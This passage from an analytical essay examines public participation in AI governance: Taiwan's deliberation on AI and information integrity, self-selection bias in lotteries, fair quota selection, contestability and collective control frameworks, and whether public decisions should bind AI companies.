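The follow-up was modest. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reports that at the April meeting, Meta and OpenAI preliminarily agreed to submit their models to the centre. All the companies also agreed that AI should be trustworthy, accurate and secure, but this didn't commit them to any specific action. The centre had opened in December 2023 and had chosen language models as its first subject, so the idea of testing them didn't come from the participants. The process was consultative. Timmy Lin, who worked at the ministry, called the participants' views "important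 references" for talks with the companies.

The organisers also limited what participants could ask for. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists four topics, three of which begin "How should large platforms use AI". Someone who thought platforms should use less AI, or hire more human moderators instead, had to fit that opinion into a discussion of how to use AI well.

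### Why lotteries still favour the willing

Choosing participants by lottery, or sortition, keeps out most fake participants, but organisers can't make the people they invite attend.

Suppose one person in ten follows AI closely. If 5 percent of these people accept an invitation and 0.5 percent of everyone else does, 200,000 invitations produce 1,000 volunteers who follow AI closely and 900 who don't. The group that is a tenth of the population makes up more than half of the volunteers. Quotas for age and gender don't correct this, because a young woman who follows AI closely and a young woman who doesn't count equally toward them.

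In Taiwan, fewer than 1 percent of the texts led to a valid reply. Tang describes the 447 participants as statistically representative of the population by gender, occupation and place of residence, among other characteristics. The ministry's own figures contradict this for work and education. About 88 percent had a college degree or higher, and 35 percent had a graduate degree, which must be far above the national level. To match the workforce, the organisers wanted 53.6 percent of participants to be people who need a computer or the internet at work, but 92.7 percent of the 436 were.

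This matters because people who rarely use computers may be easier to deceive with a deepfake, or may get their news elsewhere. 32 people can't tell us much about either possibility. An online event that lasts an afternoon also puts off people who are uncomfortable with video calls. The organisers weighted the results by gender, age and region, but not by education or computer use.

Weighting can't correct for the absence of a whole group. No one from Kinmen or Matsu, Taiwanese islands close to the Chinese coast, took part, so the organisers planned to redistribute their share to the other regions. The published results may be nominally representative by region, but they include no opinions from Kinmen or Matsu.

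### What a selection algorithm can correct

Quotas also create a less obvious problem, which a good selection algorithm can solve. Suppose an organiser has 100 volunteers and needs a panel of ten, where half are women and half are men, and half have a degree and half don't.

| Volunteers | Number | Chance with careless selection | Chance with fairer selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a degree | 40 | 0% | 5.9% |
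| Women without a degree | 10 | 50% | 26.5% |
| Men with a degree | 45 | 11.1% | 5.9% |
| Men without a degree | 5 | 0% | 47.1% |

A careless procedure might always pick five women without a degree and five men with one. This meets every quota, but the 45 volunteers who are women with a degree or men without one would have no chance of being selected. An algorithm can instead consider every panel that meets the quotas and assign each a probability, so that the smallest chance any volunteer has is as large as possible. In this example, it would sometimes pick two women without a degree and sometimes three, averaging about 2.65, and every volunteer would have at least a 5.9 percent chance.

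The chances are still unequal, because only 15 volunteers without a degree are competing for half the seats. A lottery that gave all 100 volunteers the same chance would, on average, give only one or two seats to people without a degree. An organiser has to choose between equal chances for volunteers and a panel that resembles the population, and the second seems more important when the panel is supposed to speak for people who aren't on it.

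No algorithm can select people who didn't volunteer, or balance a characteristic that nobody recorded, such as distance from a clinic. To reach people who ignore a text message, an organiser would need to fund repeated invitations, home visits, payments to participants and places where people can take part without a computer.

### Grading how much power participants have

Taiwan's ministry called the event a success, but organisers usually say this about their own events, so an independent standard would help. The Democracy Levels framework is one attempt at such a standard. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, it distinguishes several degrees of public involvement in AI, from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. Arnstein's ladder did much the same for public involvement in city planning.

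Grades like these are most useful against participation washing, provided the sponsor states its grade beforehand. If Taiwan's ministry had announced a consultation, it would have been clear that Tang's later account claimed something more. Someone also has to check what happened in practice. Facebook's vote would have received a high grade on paper because users could bind the company, but they had no realistic way of reaching the threshold.

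A grade for how much power a process gives participants doesn't show who was missing or what participants knew. The grade may even be highest where special-interest capture does the most damage. A firm that fills a binding vote with fake participants can write the rule, but in a consultation it can only mislead the sponsor.

### Contesting a rule afterwards

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, focus more on what people can do after a company decides. They argue that the public must be able to challenge AI companies' decisions collectively, outside the votes and forums the companies organise. In a democracy, officials are more careful because they know citizens can take a decision to court or complain to an ombudsman.

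Their main argument is that a majority may share an interest with a marginalised group, such as freedom from harassment, without recognising a threat to it that only that group experiences. Giving extra weight to people with strong preferences doesn't reliably help, because a majority can also feel strongly about denying others equal treatment. Discussion can conceal the exclusion if participants feel pressure to reach consensus. Nobody can assemble everyone a general-purpose model affects, because people keep finding new uses for it.

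Cohen and Suzor name three conditions that make a challenge possible. Suppose a company's panel has approved the rule "always tell users to see a doctor".

1. *People can organise.* Someone living far from a clinic may think the unhelpful answer was bad luck. A patients' group that hears the same complaint 50 times can recognise a pattern and pay somebody to pursue it.
2. *Power is separated.* If the team that wrote the rule also judges the complaint, it has a reason to reject it. Someone else should decide.
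3. *People have independent information.* The group needs evidence of how the model treats such users, from an auditor or researcher and not only from the company.

Meta's internal chatbot rules show why the third condition matters, since outsiders could not object to them until journalists had obtained the document.

Of the three standards, contestability is the most likely to reveal that a process has missed a minority, because the people affected can say so themselves. It would also expose participation washing if the company had to answer each challenge, but a complaints office with no power would itself be participation washing. Contestability protects less well against special-interest capture, because companies can organise, hire lawyers and contest rules more easily than patients can. Bogus complaints can also crowd out real ones, as they did in Beltoft and colleagues' simulation.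 Contestability reveals that participants were uninformed only if their ignorance led to a rule that somebody noticed and disliked.

Cohen and Suzor don't want every decision to be equally open to everyone. A model that evaluates people may need different procedures from one that writes text. They also don't expect official channels to replace protest, and mention activists in San Francisco who disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. But such challenges usually come after the rule has hurt someone.

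### Collective control across development

The behaviour rules that companies ask the public about are only a small part of what determines how a model behaves. *AI of the People* proposes "collective control", in which the public or its representatives have a say in many decisions during development. The first is whether to build the system for a given use. Later ones include what data to collect, who labels it and how, what type of model to use, and what training should reward.

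The paper's method comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining conflicting preferences into one decision. It treats a finished AI system as a kind of voting rule that turns people's preferences into the system's behaviour. Researchers can check this rule against axioms, which are conditions that a good rule should satisfy. A simple axiom is unanimity, which requires that the system not give answer A if everyone prefers answer B.

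Another useful condition is that people's input must be able to change the result. Participants have no influence if every set of votes that could realistically occur would produce the same outcome. Facebook's last vote fails this test. A researcher could test an AI company similarly by asking which survey results would have led it to write a different rule.

This makes the approach good at detecting participation washing and bad aggregation. Its list of decision points also helps show when an agenda is too narrow. Taiwan's participants never got to the first point, whether platforms should use AI for this purpose at all, and Canada's survey did not ask where the country should avoid AI.

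It does less to address the other failures. An axiom protects a minority only if the data include that minority's preferences, and the paper acknowledges that finding and empowering marginalised people requires other kinds of work. A fair rule applied to uninformed answers still produces an uninformed result. The paper therefore says that the public will usually need to deliberate first, or that advocacy groups and regulators with enough expertise will represent it. But a company with a stake in the outcome can fund or lobby these representatives, as the California coalition showed.

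Some people's preferences may also deserve more weight at some stages, so somebody has to set the weights. The paper suggests a deliberative council with expert advisers, but choosing the council raises the same problem, which is the regress that Steingrüber and Baum described. The framework is also purely conceptual so far, with no trial involving real stakeholders, so it provides no evidence of how much the process would cost a company or whether people would want to vote on data labelling.

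### Should the result bind the company?

The hardest question for any of these standards is whether a company should promise in advance to do what the public decides. There are serious reasons not to. Developers sometimes have to change a rule within days because users have found a way to extract something dangerous, but a panel takes weeks or months to organise. A panel also can't weigh a security flaw that the company has to keep secret. And participants could vote for something illegal, such as having the model reveal private facts about named people. The company, not the people who voted for the rule, would be responsible for the harm.

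The problem of speed is fairly easy to solve. A company could keep the power to change a rule in an emergency, as long as the change expires after, say, three months unless a panel approves it. Panels can also be quick. In Taiwan, less than seven weeks passed between the experts' meeting on the briefing materials and the deliberation itself, although the organisers had presumably begun planning earlier.

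Paris has one way to address the worry about illegal or unworkable rules. In July 2024, its city council adopted a bill on homelessness that the city's permanent citizens' assembly had helped to write. Claudia Chwalisz describes the process in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues. Assembly members met politicians and civil servants three times and turned 43 ideas into 20 measures, checking whether each was feasible and what the city was already doing. The assembly approved the text unanimously before the council debated it. The city promised to review progress after a year.

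An AI company could do the same by having its lawyers and safety staff join the drafting, where participants could question them. OpenAI's participants, for example, might then have suggested a narrower rule on tailored political content.

Elected councillors still had the final vote in Paris, so it is not quite an example of a binding public decision. Officials who help with the drafting can also talk citizens out of good ideas, and more than half of the original items disappeared or merged with others along the way. Chwalisz runs DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, and relies partly on an interview with the assembly's secretary general, so a critical participant might describe the process differently.

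The safety objection is harder to answer. A company could exclude its most dangerous subjects, such as bioweapons, and let the public decide only on defaults that the company can reverse if they go wrong. This seems right in principle, but the company would then decide what counts as dangerous, and could apply that label to anything that threatens its profits. An independent reviewer with access to the confidential evidence could check those exclusions, which is the separation of powers that Cohen and Suzor recommend.

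A promise also means little if the company can withdraw it. Facebook used its last user vote to abolish voting. The Paris assembly's role has been part of the city council's governance regulations since 2021, so officials can't simply stop listening when they dislike a proposal. A company would need something comparable, such as a contract with an outside body, a provision in its corporate charter or a legal duty that a regulator enforces.

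Binding decisions make sense for some defaults under these conditions, but they make every earlier step matter more. Suppose Taiwan had promised to adopt any proposal with two-thirds support. Compulsory disclosure of algorithms would have passed with 83 percent before the deliberation and failed with 56 percent after it. A platform would have had a strong reason to try to influence the handbook or the choice of experts, and people who don't use computers at work would have been bound by a decision that only 32 of them took part in.
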